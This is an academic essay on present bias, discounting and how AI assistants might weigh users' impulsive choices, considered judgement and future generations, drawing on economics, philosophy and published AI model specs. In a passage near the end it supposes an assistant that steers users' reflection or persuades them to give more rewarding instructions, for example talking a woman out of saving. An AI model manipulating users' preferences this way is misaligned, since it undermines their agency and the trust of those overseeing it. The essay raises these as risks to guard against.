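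Purification is supposed to answer that question by working out what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats people as rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells. Psychologists can explain a good deal about the shell, but economists simply assume that the agent inside it exists. Some point to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and take the slow one to be the rational agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and mainly helps the fast one when it gets into difficulty, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

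They test the idea with a character called SuperReasoner, who has the feelings of an ordinary man named Joe but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can follow Joe's inclination for whatever is in front without making any error of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the layout too, and we could learn nothing from them about a hidden preference of Joe's.

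In the same paper, Infante and colleagues argue against a method from the study of risk that closely resembles setting β to 1. Researchers who use the method estimate how far a person's choices depart from the standard theory, replace the estimated parameters with the "unbiased" values, and call the result the person's true preferences. In one well-known problem, people choose as if they misjudged the probabilities, even though the experimenter has told them what the probabilities are. Infante and colleagues conclude that the model describes these choices but doesn't show that a false belief lies behind them. Likewise, someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow needn't have any false belief about tomorrow.

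This is a good argument against inferring an error from a parameter, but it doesn't fully deal with self-control. Infante and colleagues say that if SuperReasoner did conclude that fruit was better, his self-control would let him resist the cake. So the argument supports Joe's choice of cake only if Joe has not judged which food is better. The gym-goer who bought a membership in order to exercise had apparently made such a judgment. Purification also may not need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends it as a matter of structural rationality, without claiming that there is a second reasoner inside the person.

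### Departing from the exponential curve

Economists often treat any departure from exponential discounting as irrational. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender argues that the experiments don't support this view and that the principle behind it is weak.

Suppose a man prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, as a hyperbolic discounter might. He holds both preferences at the same moment, so he hasn't changed his mind. He will reverse a preference only if he takes the $100 when the year is up. Economists expect him to, because they assume he will feel the same about a week's wait then as he does now. Callender calls this assumption invariance, and it can easily fail. In a year the man may have more money and be happy to wait.

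Most discounting experiments question people on only one date, so their results can't be used to distinguish a reversal from a failure of invariance. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria that questioned people twice. About 43 per cent changed their preferences between the two dates, but only about half of those had departed from exponential discounting on a single date. Among the others, the changes were associated with a shortage of cash after unexpected drops in income. An assistant that estimated β from one questionnaire and then corrected for it could be correcting a reversal that would never have happened.

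Some people do reverse their preferences, and the usual objection is that a trader could exploit them by charging for each change of mind. Callender replies that the trader would have to know when the change was coming and what the person would pay, and few of us meet such traders. He also doubts that a person's earlier preferences should bind them. If someone bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years ago, we would find that strange rather than rational. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, thinks that all discounting of one's own well-being is irrational, but he accepts Callender's conditional claim that if any discounting is permissible, non-exponential discounting is too.

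Callender makes a large concession, however, about periods much shorter than ten years. Someone who sets an alarm for work will be much the same person in the morning, with the same need for an income. In such cases, he grants, exponential discounting is the right standard. He suspects that these cases are rare, but nearly all the lapses that proponents of correction most want to prevent are of this kind. The gym-goer's values don't change between the front desk and the weights, and someone who puts off a report until tomorrow will be much the same person then. Callender's argument is a good reason not to hold people to the plans they made when young, but a much weaker reason to defer to someone's impatience for a cigarette tonight.

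### The planner's authority

One common model of self-control divides a person into a planner, who thinks about the long term, and a doer, who acts in the present. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that siding with the planner is a choice that needs its own defence.

One defence of siding with the planner is that the planner's preferences are higher-order, because they concern what sort of person to be. Callender, drawing on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, asks why such preferences should always take priority. He used to like coffee ice cream and now likes chocolate. Coffee seems more sophisticated to him, and he aspires to be sophisticated, but that doesn't mean he should order it. People often revise their aspirations after discovering what they enjoy, and are often glad they did. Planners can also postpone too much. Callender mentions South Korea's long working week,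 which some people blame on a norm against giving up later benefits for present ones.

The objection works well against anyone who assumes that the calmer self is right. It is weaker for recurring temptations. Someone tempted by O'Donoghue and Rabin's daily snack would accept a rule against it, so the doer and the planner agree. They don't agree about a single temptation, so the objection still applies there.

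### Ranking only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try not to take sides between a person's earlier and later choices. They note that some people trust the earlier choice because it is made at a distance from the temptation, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Choices alone can't settle this, so they call one option better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. This has to hold in every situation that counts as evidence, whatever the default, the order of the menu or the date of the decision. Where the person's choices conflict, the two options stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle.

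They also work out what the rule implies for someone with quasi-hyperbolic preferences who foresees their own later choices. Write u(a_t) for the utility that plan A gives t years from now. Plan A is better than plan B if

Σ (βδ)^t u(a_t) > u(b_0) + β Σ δ^t u(b_t),

where the first sum starts at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. Plan B gets the person's ordinary discounting, with β applied once. Plan A has to win even with β applied again for every year of delay.

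Suppose β = 0.8, δ = 0.98 a year, utility is measured in dollars, and the choice is between $100 in one year and x dollars in two. The $100 is worth 78.4 on both sides of the inequality, while the later sum is worth 0.6147x on the left and 0.7683x on the right. Under the rule, the later sum is therefore better if x is above about 128 and worse if x is below about 102. The rule does not rank the two options if x is between those values.

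| Choice | Earlier $100 is better | No ranking | Later sum is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or x in 1 year | x below $128 | None | x above $128 |
| $100 in 1 year or x in 2 years | x below $102 | $102 to $128 | x above $128 |
| $100 in 10 years or x in 11 years | x below $14 | $14 to $950 | x above $950 |

The last row is useless as financial advice, because an assistant that followed the rule could not say whether $900 in eleven years was better than $100 in ten. The gap is so wide because the rule counts every way of arranging the decision, including ones that present a new temptation each year, and each temptation can reduce the value of waiting by another fifth. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

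The first row has a different problem. It has no gap, and the rule favors impatience, ranking $100 now above $120 in a year. This is because the model starts today, so it contains no earlier date on which the person could have chosen to wait. If the model started a year earlier, the same choice would move to the second row, where $120 falls in the gap. Whether the rule favors impatience depends on when the analyst's record begins, which has nothing to do with what the person values. An assistant that a woman installed on payday might rank spending first, while one she had installed well beforehand would leave spending and waiting unranked.

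Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to narrow the gaps by discarding some choices as poor evidence. They say that suitable exclusions can even justify the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1. Their middle course can therefore support correcting present bias, depending on which choices the analyst discards.

### Addiction and regretted spending

Addiction is the hardest case for anyone who wants to respect choices as they are, and most of these writers make some allowance for it. Infante and colleagues say that a model with two competing systems is "perhaps reasonable" for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, but they object to applying it to everyday inconsistency. In one such model, for example, students are so cautious with small gambles in the laboratory because they have deliberately limited their own access to cash.

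In their earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel treated a choice as suspect, and excluded it, if the circumstances impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what they wanted to do. This seems right for a heroin user in withdrawal, but it is much harder to apply to someone who buys shoes on payday. Although the exception is reasonable, someone has to decide how much craving counts as impairment, and therefore when to overrule people, which is the kind of judgement that respecting choices was supposed to avoid.

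Studies have linked hyperbolic discounting with addiction, and Callender worries that doctors might one day screen people for genes associated with impatience and treat carriers to make them more patient. He thinks impatience may be a result of hard and uncertain lives rather than their cause, since such lives make it sensible to take what is available now. If so, improving those lives would do more good than changing people's discount rates. This is a sound warning about policy, but it doesn't help a smoker with a secure, comfortable life who has been trying to quit for twenty years.

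Regretted spending is easier to defend. Callender imagines someone who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and wakes up on Monday among empty bottles and unpaid bills. Like the thirty-year-old who regrets her saving at seventy, this person may never have broken a plan. An assistant that blocked every purchase its owner would later regret would also block many that the owner had considered carefully. But anyone who defends the spending this way has to say that the person made no mistake on Friday night, even though they will be paying for it for years.

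### Serving the choice or widening the options

These arguments point to two different designs for an AI system. One system would predict what the person will choose when the moment comes, and help them do it. It would predict that the woman with the savings plan will spend her $300 on about three paydays in four, and would keep the money ready. When the gym-goer wanted to leave, it would order the taxi. Such a system needs a good model of behaviour but doesn't need a theory of which choices are mistakes.

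The weakness of a system that respects people's choices as they are is that it would influence the choices it was predicting. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate nudging people towards better decisions, make a similar point about a cafeteria. The director has to put something at the front of the counter, and whatever goes there will sell better. They conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers best off. Infante and colleagues answer that this requires customers to have stable preferences underneath their choices, and that nobody has shown they do. They may be right, but the director still has to choose an arrangement. Similarly, if a budgeting app shows the shops first and the savings account three screens down, it will predict spending correctly, partly because its layout encourages spending. The rule "respect the choice" doesn't help the app's designers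 decide what to put on the first screen.

The other design would widen people's options without ranking them. The closest basis for it in this literature is Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion, which Infante and colleagues recommend as a way to respect people's choices without looking for underlying preferences. They add that citizens who know their choices vary with context might still want public officials to respect those choices. An assistant built this way would make saving as easy as spending, explain the consequences of each, and leave the decision to the user.

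The assistant could also offer to lock the savings account, since some people want that. But a lock removes later options. If the woman locks the account in January and asks the assistant to open it in June, it has to refuse one of her two requests. The designers could compromise by having the assistant open the account after a week's notice, but they would still have to choose how long the notice should be, and so decide how far her choice in January should bind her in June.

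## The case for letting people's considered judgement decide

The designers of the savings lock could let the woman set the notice period herself. They would ask her at a quiet moment, show her what she would gain and give up by saving, and follow her choice, whether she picked a month, a day, or no lock at all.

On this view, what people value is what they would stand by after thinking it over in good conditions. Neither their impulsive choices nor the economist's model of exponential discounting settles the matter. Considered judgement can favour either future benefits or present ones. A smoker who thinks it over and still wants to quit should get help quitting, and a pensioner who thinks it over and decides she has saved enough should get help booking a cruise. Proponents disagree about how to find out what someone would stand by, and their methods can give different answers for the same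 person.

### Endorsed, informed and extrapolated wishes

The simplest method is to learn people's higher-order preferences directly by asking which of their wants they endorse. If the woman says that she wants to save and wishes she hadn't spent the money, the assistant can treat the nine paydays as lapses. If she says that the resolution was her sister's idea, it can drop the subject. The assistant could not learn which is true from her twelve choices alone.

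But a person asked for her considered judgement can only answer from what she currently believes. Idealized preferences are meant to correct for this. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) defines them as the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system might estimate them. The system could model people as still learning what they like, replace false beliefs with true ones in that model, and then account for the limits of their reasoning to infer what they would want if they thought harder.

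Suppose the woman thinks $300 a month for thirty years will come to $108,000, because she has forgotten about interest. At 4 per cent a year it would come to about $208,000. If learning this would make her want to save, then saving is her informed preference, and the assistant should help her save even though she has never asked it to.

If she already knew the figure, the correction changes nothing. The gym-goer knows what exercise involves, and most smokers know that smoking is bad for them. So for present bias, the result of idealizing her preferences depends mostly on what "rational" means. If it means having a β of 1, idealizing her preferences amounts to applying the long-run criterion. If it means only knowing the facts and reasoning well, she may understand everything and still care more about tonight, much as SuperReasoner could know all about cake and fruit and still take whichever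 was in front.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the most ambitious proposal. It describes a superintelligent AI that acts for humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

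The same extrapolation can be applied to one person, though Yudkowsky didn't design it for household budgets. If the woman wishes she were better at saving, the system would extrapolate from a version of her who is better at saving, and so would decide against the self who enjoys payday before any thinking began. Imagining that she knew more and thought faster doesn't bias the result in this way. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to hold back when small changes in the extrapolation led to very different answers, so the system should leave her alone if her conclusion depended on which argument she heard first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such a principle into practice.

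### Training on wishes and on hindsight

Asking people is much easier to test, and researchers have tried it with recommendation systems. In *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders that targeted either people's actual preferences or what they would ideally want. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, targeting ideal preferences led to somewhat fewer clicks, but users felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to want to use it again.

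These results are encouraging and suggest that a company might not lose money by giving up some clicks. But the evidence of benefit comes from users' own ratings, which show that people approved of the recommendations, not that their lives improved.

Stated wishes can also be biased. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts from their own feeds. Users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the posts showed less anger and hostility towards political opponents, but may have included more that agreed with users' existing views. Neither experiment isolated present bias. People click on things they don't endorse for many reasons, including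 curiosity and outrage.

Developers can also collect feedback after people have seen the consequences of an AI's answer. They usually ask raters to judge an answer right after reading it, so raters have to guess the outcome, and the AI can get a high rating by encouraging an optimistic guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for their rating. They tested this on AI advisers, including a shopping assistant. Advisers trained this way served users' goals better than advisers trained on immediate feedback, and human users were more satisfied with them. All the feedback used in training came from simulations.

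Asking people afterwards mainly fixes a problem of information. A shopper who gets home and finds that the television lacks a promised feature has learned something new, but the woman with the savings plan already knew on payday what she was giving up. If an assistant asks her a month later, she has already had the pleasure and has only the bill left. She may disapprove of her choice even if it wasn't a mistake, like the woman who saved at thirty and regrets it at seventy.

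The preferences a system serves therefore depend partly on when it collects its evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports an analysis of this by Micah Carroll and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they gave their demonstrations, training on human feedback favours their judgements after the interaction, and recommenders favour whatever engages them in the moment.

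### A standard for assistants instead of a preference to satisfy

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a complete record of someone's informed preferences would be the wrong target. People work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, often at the time of choosing, and some values can't be traded off at a fixed rate. The woman may have no settled preference between putting $300 into savings and sending it to her brother. A system that fits a reward function to her choices must give each option a number, so it will rank them anyway and may steer her towards the higher-ranked one.

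Preferences also change, and better information explains only some of the changes. A person may take up a religion, or practise an art to appreciate it more, and the later preferences are no more rational than the earlier ones. People's preferences may also adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. If an AI serves a person's current preferences, it might shift those preferences in undesirable ways. If it instead combines the person's preferences from different times, someone must decide how much weight each time gets, which raises the discounting problem again.

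So they propose that a system should instead aim to meet the standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something similar, because raters comparing a model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. A good assistant would admit that it may not know what the person values. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It would respect the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them.

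For the woman on payday, these requirements conflict. A good assistant should favour saving if saving expresses her values and the new shoes are an impulse, but it should stay neutral if she faces a hard choice between two good things. To tell which case it is in, the assistant needs some view about whether her impatience is one of her values, which was the original question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide on a standard collectively, and they don't claim to have a definitive one themselves. A collective decision would at least be public, unlike a designer's choice of discount rate in the code. They also accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually happy to trade price against quality. A tool that only moves money on payday may not count as narrow, because its effects last until retirement.

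### Limits on how an assistant may change people

Kanwal and Tran observe that AI systems will influence what people want whether or not anyone intends it, so they propose rules for that influence. They describe four layers of preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, long-standing commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. Present bias shows up in the short-term wants. The woman's preferences therefore include both the shoes and the savings plan, in different layers.

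In their model, the AI's actions change a person's preferences and beliefs as well as the outside world. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five constraints. It cannot observe well-being directly, so it works from an estimate.

- **Coherence.** Each period has a score D for how far the layers conflict, and the total Σ γ^t D must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by the preferences they have by then.
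- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not be expected to increase the person's factual errors on matters that affect their preferences.
- **Empowerment.** The less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

This is more precise than telling an assistant to respect reflection, which makes it easier to see where time preference still matters. The γ in the coherence constraint is a discount factor. Kanwal and Tran allow it to be below 1 "when appropriate", so a designer must decide how much a conflict next year matters compared with one today. Reflective endorsement also depends on the closing date. Callender's reveller would endorse his wild weekend on Saturday night but condemn it on Monday morning. Kanwal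 and Tran use a single closing date for simplicity, but mention that a designer could require endorsement over a longer window.

The limits on influence are stricter than they look. Suppose we measure the woman's preference by the share of her $300 that she wants to save. Without an assistant it would stay at 25 per cent, and with one it rises by 5 percentage points a month, so after a year the gap between the two is 60 points. Kanwal and Tran limit the sum of the monthly gaps, which after a year is 5 + 10 + … + 60 = 390 points. A lasting change is counted again every month, so a lasting good habit uses up far more of the limit than a brief craze.

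They also set a maximum for each step, intended to limit speed. As written, though, the formula caps the whole gap in any month, not the change since the previous month. With a cap of 20 points, the assistant would break the rule in the fifth month even if it had never moved her by more than 5 points at a time. Capping the monthly change instead would be easy, but the assistant could then move her a long way in small steps.

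Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, where leaving someone alone may harm their agency more than intervening would. They present the framework as a sketch and leave open the limits, the baseline and how to measure preferences. So far, designers can use it to identify the choices they are making, but not to decide between the options.

### Advisers who point out the inconsistency

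A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person who relies on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies this duty to AI systems. It distinguishes an obedience model of loyalty, in which the fiduciary follows instructions, from a best-interests model, in which the fiduciary uses more discretion on the person's behalf. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model for AI because users can't give complete instructions to a complex system, and the system's design may manipulate the instructions they do give. They give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

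A fiduciary assistant could respect the woman's considered judgement by telling her that she had planned to save every month but had done so in three months out of twelve. It would then ask whether she wanted to change the plan or get help keeping it. If she chose to change it, the assistant would accept her decision.

Benthall and Shekman go further, suggesting that a fiduciary adviser might usefully correct inconsistencies. They cite Puaschunder's argument that a data fiduciary may even have a duty to be more patient than the people it serves. In their version, the AI infers a person's rewards by assuming a certain level of patience, then makes recommendations as if the person were more patient.

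The thirty-year-old who takes 1 unit of well-being now over 2 units at seventy has a discount factor of about 0.97 a year. If the adviser raises the factor to 0.985, the 2 units at seventy are worth 1.09 units now, and it recommends waiting. She has broken no plan, so the change corrects no inconsistency and reflects only a different view of how much her old age should count. She can at least ignore a recommendation. Some fiduciary rules give the person less say. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee need not sell shares just because a beneficiary objects to the companies on political grounds.

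### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in May 2026, Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. They want Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", without being paternalistic or dishonest, and to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". They warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones.

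Askell and Carlsmith appeal to considered judgement when they discuss dependence on AI: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if the user has said they want to improve. Askell and Carlsmith apply this test to reliance and don't extend it to every conflict between present and future interests. They say that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way. By analogy, Claude might mention the savings plan once and then help the woman buy the shoes.

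OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, which matters when an assistant remembers a resolution the user made months earlier.

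In Newsroom America's summary, none of the five values contrasts short-term wishes with long-term interests. OpenAI's earlier explanation of the Spec comes closer. In it, OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This counts against a chatbot that keeps people talking past midnight to improve its usage figures, but someone still has to judge which hours are beneficial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who asks on payday to cancel a savings plan would be a difficult case.

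### Is reflection neutral?

People usually reflect when nothing is tempting them, and this timing may determine what they conclude. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion also uses the preferences people have at such moments, so an assistant that asks the woman about her spending only between paydays is applying that criterion and getting her to endorse it. People may also be wrong when they are calm, because they have to imagine the pleasure they are giving up and may underestimate it.

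Defenders can reply that the tempted self is no more neutral than the calm one, and that the assistant can ask the person at both times. If someone would accept a rule against daily snacks even with a snack in front of them, the assistant has no conflict to resolve. If the answers differ, the assistant can show the person both and ask which to follow next time. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reply may also depend on when the assistant asks. Evidence that some people pay to restrict their later choices supports the defenders a little, because paying is a stronger sign of endorsement than a remark in a calm moment.

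The objection is also much weaker for steady discounting. Considering a choice from a distance removes the effect of β but not of δ, so a thirty-year-old can still give her well-being at seventy a weight of 30 per cent after calm reflection. Calm reflection also sometimes favours the present, as when someone looks back on years of overwork and decides to take more holidays.

The answers also depend on the wording of the question. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the two carried the same information. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assistant might get one answer if it asked the woman whether she wanted to save more and another if it asked whether she wanted to give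 up things she enjoyed. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences affects how those preferences form.

An assistant could ask the same question in several ways and act only on answers that stay the same. This would probably work for a smoker who has said for twenty years that he wants to quit. It would work badly for estimating how much someone cares about the year 2060, since few people have a number in mind and they may come up with one only because they were asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept having no estimate in such cases, because they think an assistant should leave a preference incomplete when the person has not formed one.

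The most serious worry is that an AI that helps people reflect can also steer them, because it chooses which facts to mention, in what order and on what day. If its training rewards it for users' later approval, it can earn that approval by giving good advice or by changing what users approve of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a system that earns more reward from some instructions than from others has an incentive to persuade the user to give those instructions. A budgeting assistant might talk the woman out of saving because a user with no savings goal is easier to satisfy.

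Kanwal and Tran describe a very cautious safeguard that Carroll and colleagues considered. Under it, the AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to often lead to inaction. For example, it would be hard for the AI to help a smoker quit if he might one day be glad that he had kept smoking.

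A more modest protection is the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which rules out designs that conflict with the user's best interests, such as an assistant that earns commission from shops while helping people reflect on their spending. The designers could also have a separate system check whether users' goals drift in ways that suit the company, and could encourage people to talk over large decisions with someone they trust. These protections wouldn't remove all influence from reflection. But friends, banks and advertisers already influence the woman's spending, and an assistant that openly asks what she wants and lets her change her answer at least gives her a chance to object.

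An assistant can ask a woman how much her own old age should count, and her answer carries authority because she will be the one to live it. She can think just as carefully about how much her descendants in 2300 should count, but they would bear the consequences of her answer and can't take part in the decision because they are not yet born.

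## The case for giving future people equal weight whatever preferences say

Suppose the woman with the savings plan thinks hard about her descendants in 2300 and decides that each of them counts for a hundredth as much as she does. An AI system could learn her view by asking her, but according to a long line of philosophers, it would learn nothing from her answer about how much those descendants matter, because that is a moral question. On this view, a survey of living people can't settle the question, just as a survey of drivers couldn't settle how much pedestrians matter.

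A person's authority over their own old age doesn't extend to other people's lives, and trust law reflects this difference. A trustee who manages money for a widow during her lifetime and for her grandchildren afterwards isn't allowed to run down the fund just because the widow wants it.

### Dates and places

Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, looked for moral principles that are obviously true when stated clearly, and found only a few. One concerns a single life: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He thought of a person's good as a quantity made up of parts, and moving a part to a later date doesn't make it smaller. He still allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, and accepted that a week ten years from now could matter more than this week if we will be better able to enjoy it.

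Another of Sidgwick's principles applies the same reasoning to different people. The good of everyone together is also a whole made up of parts, and no individual's good matters more than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The principle is not limited to people alive now. Derek Parfit is the most influential modern writer on the subject, and Moller (2006) traces Parfit's case for future people back to Sidgwick and the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey.

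The comparison with distance in space is much older. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates likened the pull of near pleasures to the way nearby objects look larger (Podgorski 2024, *Rationality and Time Bias*). Nobody concludes that a ship's crew matter less because the ship looks tiny on the horizon. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (Mogensen 2019) quotes a recent version by the philosopher Simon Caney, who says that a person's place in time doesn't make them more deserving or their needs less pressing.

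Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination", without further argument. But three years earlier, in a talk to a private discussion society, he had described a picture of the world "drawn to perspective", with the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time, so the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes the talk and is convinced by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that it expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper expressed the rate he thought right for society. If so, inferring Ramsey's ethics from his feelings would have given a value-learning system the wrong answer.

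### One's own future and other people's

Sidgwick's principle of temporal neutrality within a life implies that discounting one's own future is irrational, while his principle of impartiality between lives implies that discounting other people is unjust.

Greene defends the first with the example of someone who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow, mainly because now is sooner. Most economists would object only if the same person would also prefer two cookies in eight days to one in seven. Greene objects even without that reversal, because the person accepts less pleasure by their own reckoning, and for an arbitrary reason. The objection therefore applies to exponential discounting too. Greene compares an economist who quotes Sidgwick in support of a constant discount rate to someone who defends a flat tax by quoting an anarchist opposed to all taxes.

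Callender, who defends discounting, replies that nobody prefers a benefit purely because it is sooner, since other considerations, such as ageing and approaching death, always play a part. Greene answers that a bad reason is still bad when it accompanies a good one, as when a customer picks a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to cause food poisoning. This is a fair reply, but Greene accepts that psychologists can't yet show how much of people's impatience comes from nearness itself, so the designers of a value-learning system wouldn't know how much of it to remove.

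Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether we can ever criticize what people want, rather than only how consistent their wants are. Podgorski imagines Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on Monday. If a strong desire is enough to justify a choice, it is hard to say what Garfield has got wrong, and just as hard to fault someone who wants their pleasures early. Calling Garfield irrational means giving up some popular theories on which our reasons come from our desires. Appealing to self-interest doesn't avoid the problem, because people can reasonably put other things, such as making beautiful art, ahead of their own well-being.

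The case for impartiality doesn't depend on whether that argument succeeds. An egoist could give his own seventies as much weight as the present and still leave nothing to anyone. Greene could not accuse him of choosing a worse life for himself, because what happens in 2300 isn't part of his life.

Parfit, as Podgorski explains, was one of several philosophers who thought that people may reasonably care less about their future selves as psychological links, such as memories and intentions, weaken. Yet he opposed applying a standard discount rate to future people. Podgorski points out that these links don't always weaken with time. A student about to go through a brief socialist phase may have more in common with herself at forty than with herself next year. Podgorski also doubts that weak links justify caring less, since we wouldn't think a stranger's suffering less important because the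 stranger doesn't share our beliefs.

The two views have different implications for a value-learning system. Under temporal neutrality, the system would remove all discounting from its model of what a person wants for themselves. It would then advise the thirty-year-old to save more for her seventies, but it could still let her refuse, since an irrational choice about her own life may be hers to make.

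Impartiality would apply to the system's decisions that affect other people, not to those about her own retirement. If a town used the system to plan sea defences, the system would learn from residents how bad a flood is, then count a flood in 2150 as just as bad for the people it hits as one in 2030.

A planner who gives future people's well-being equal weight can still discount money. Economists' standard formula, taken from Ramsey's work, is r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate for money, or more exactly for consumption. Here δ is the yearly rate at which people's well-being loses weight, so equal weight means a δ of 0. (In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, where δ is a multiplier, no discounting means a δ of 1.) The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. With δ at 0, η at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the planner would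 discount money by 2 per cent a year because future recipients would be richer. The economist Nicholas Stern, who rejects pure time preference, adds 0.1 per cent a year for the chance that humanity won't survive to receive the benefit.

### Discounting for kinship

You can care more about some people without thinking that others have a lower moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that everyone else should care most about her. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. He argues that Caney's argument fails because agent-relative reasons can justify discounting future people.

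Under common-sense morality, we may strongly favour the next generation, who are our children or our nephews and nieces. We may favour our grandchildren somewhat less, and each later generation less again. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship, because when people live matters only as a rough guide to how closely they are related to us.

One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to justify an ordinary discount rate is that "special relations make no moral difference" when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen replies that this is hard to believe. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, it may be permissible to divert it towards one, but many of us would think differently if the one were our own child. He adds that major policies change who is born, so a few centuries from now there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. On some accounts, that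 means we haven't harmed the people living then.

The trolley case shows that kinship can strengthen the reason not to harm someone, but it doesn't show that distant relatives have a weaker claim than strangers, and Parfit's other objection depends on that point. We owe some concern to everyone, and kinship adds to it. The addition shrinks as the relationship grows more distant, but the basic concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate eventually gives the descendant less weight than the stranger.

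Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must therefore fall towards zero. Ramsey had noticed that a falling rate can make generations disagree about the same plan. If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would weigh 2050 against 2000 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational, because inconsistency is a fault within one person's outlook, and generations are different people with different loyalties.

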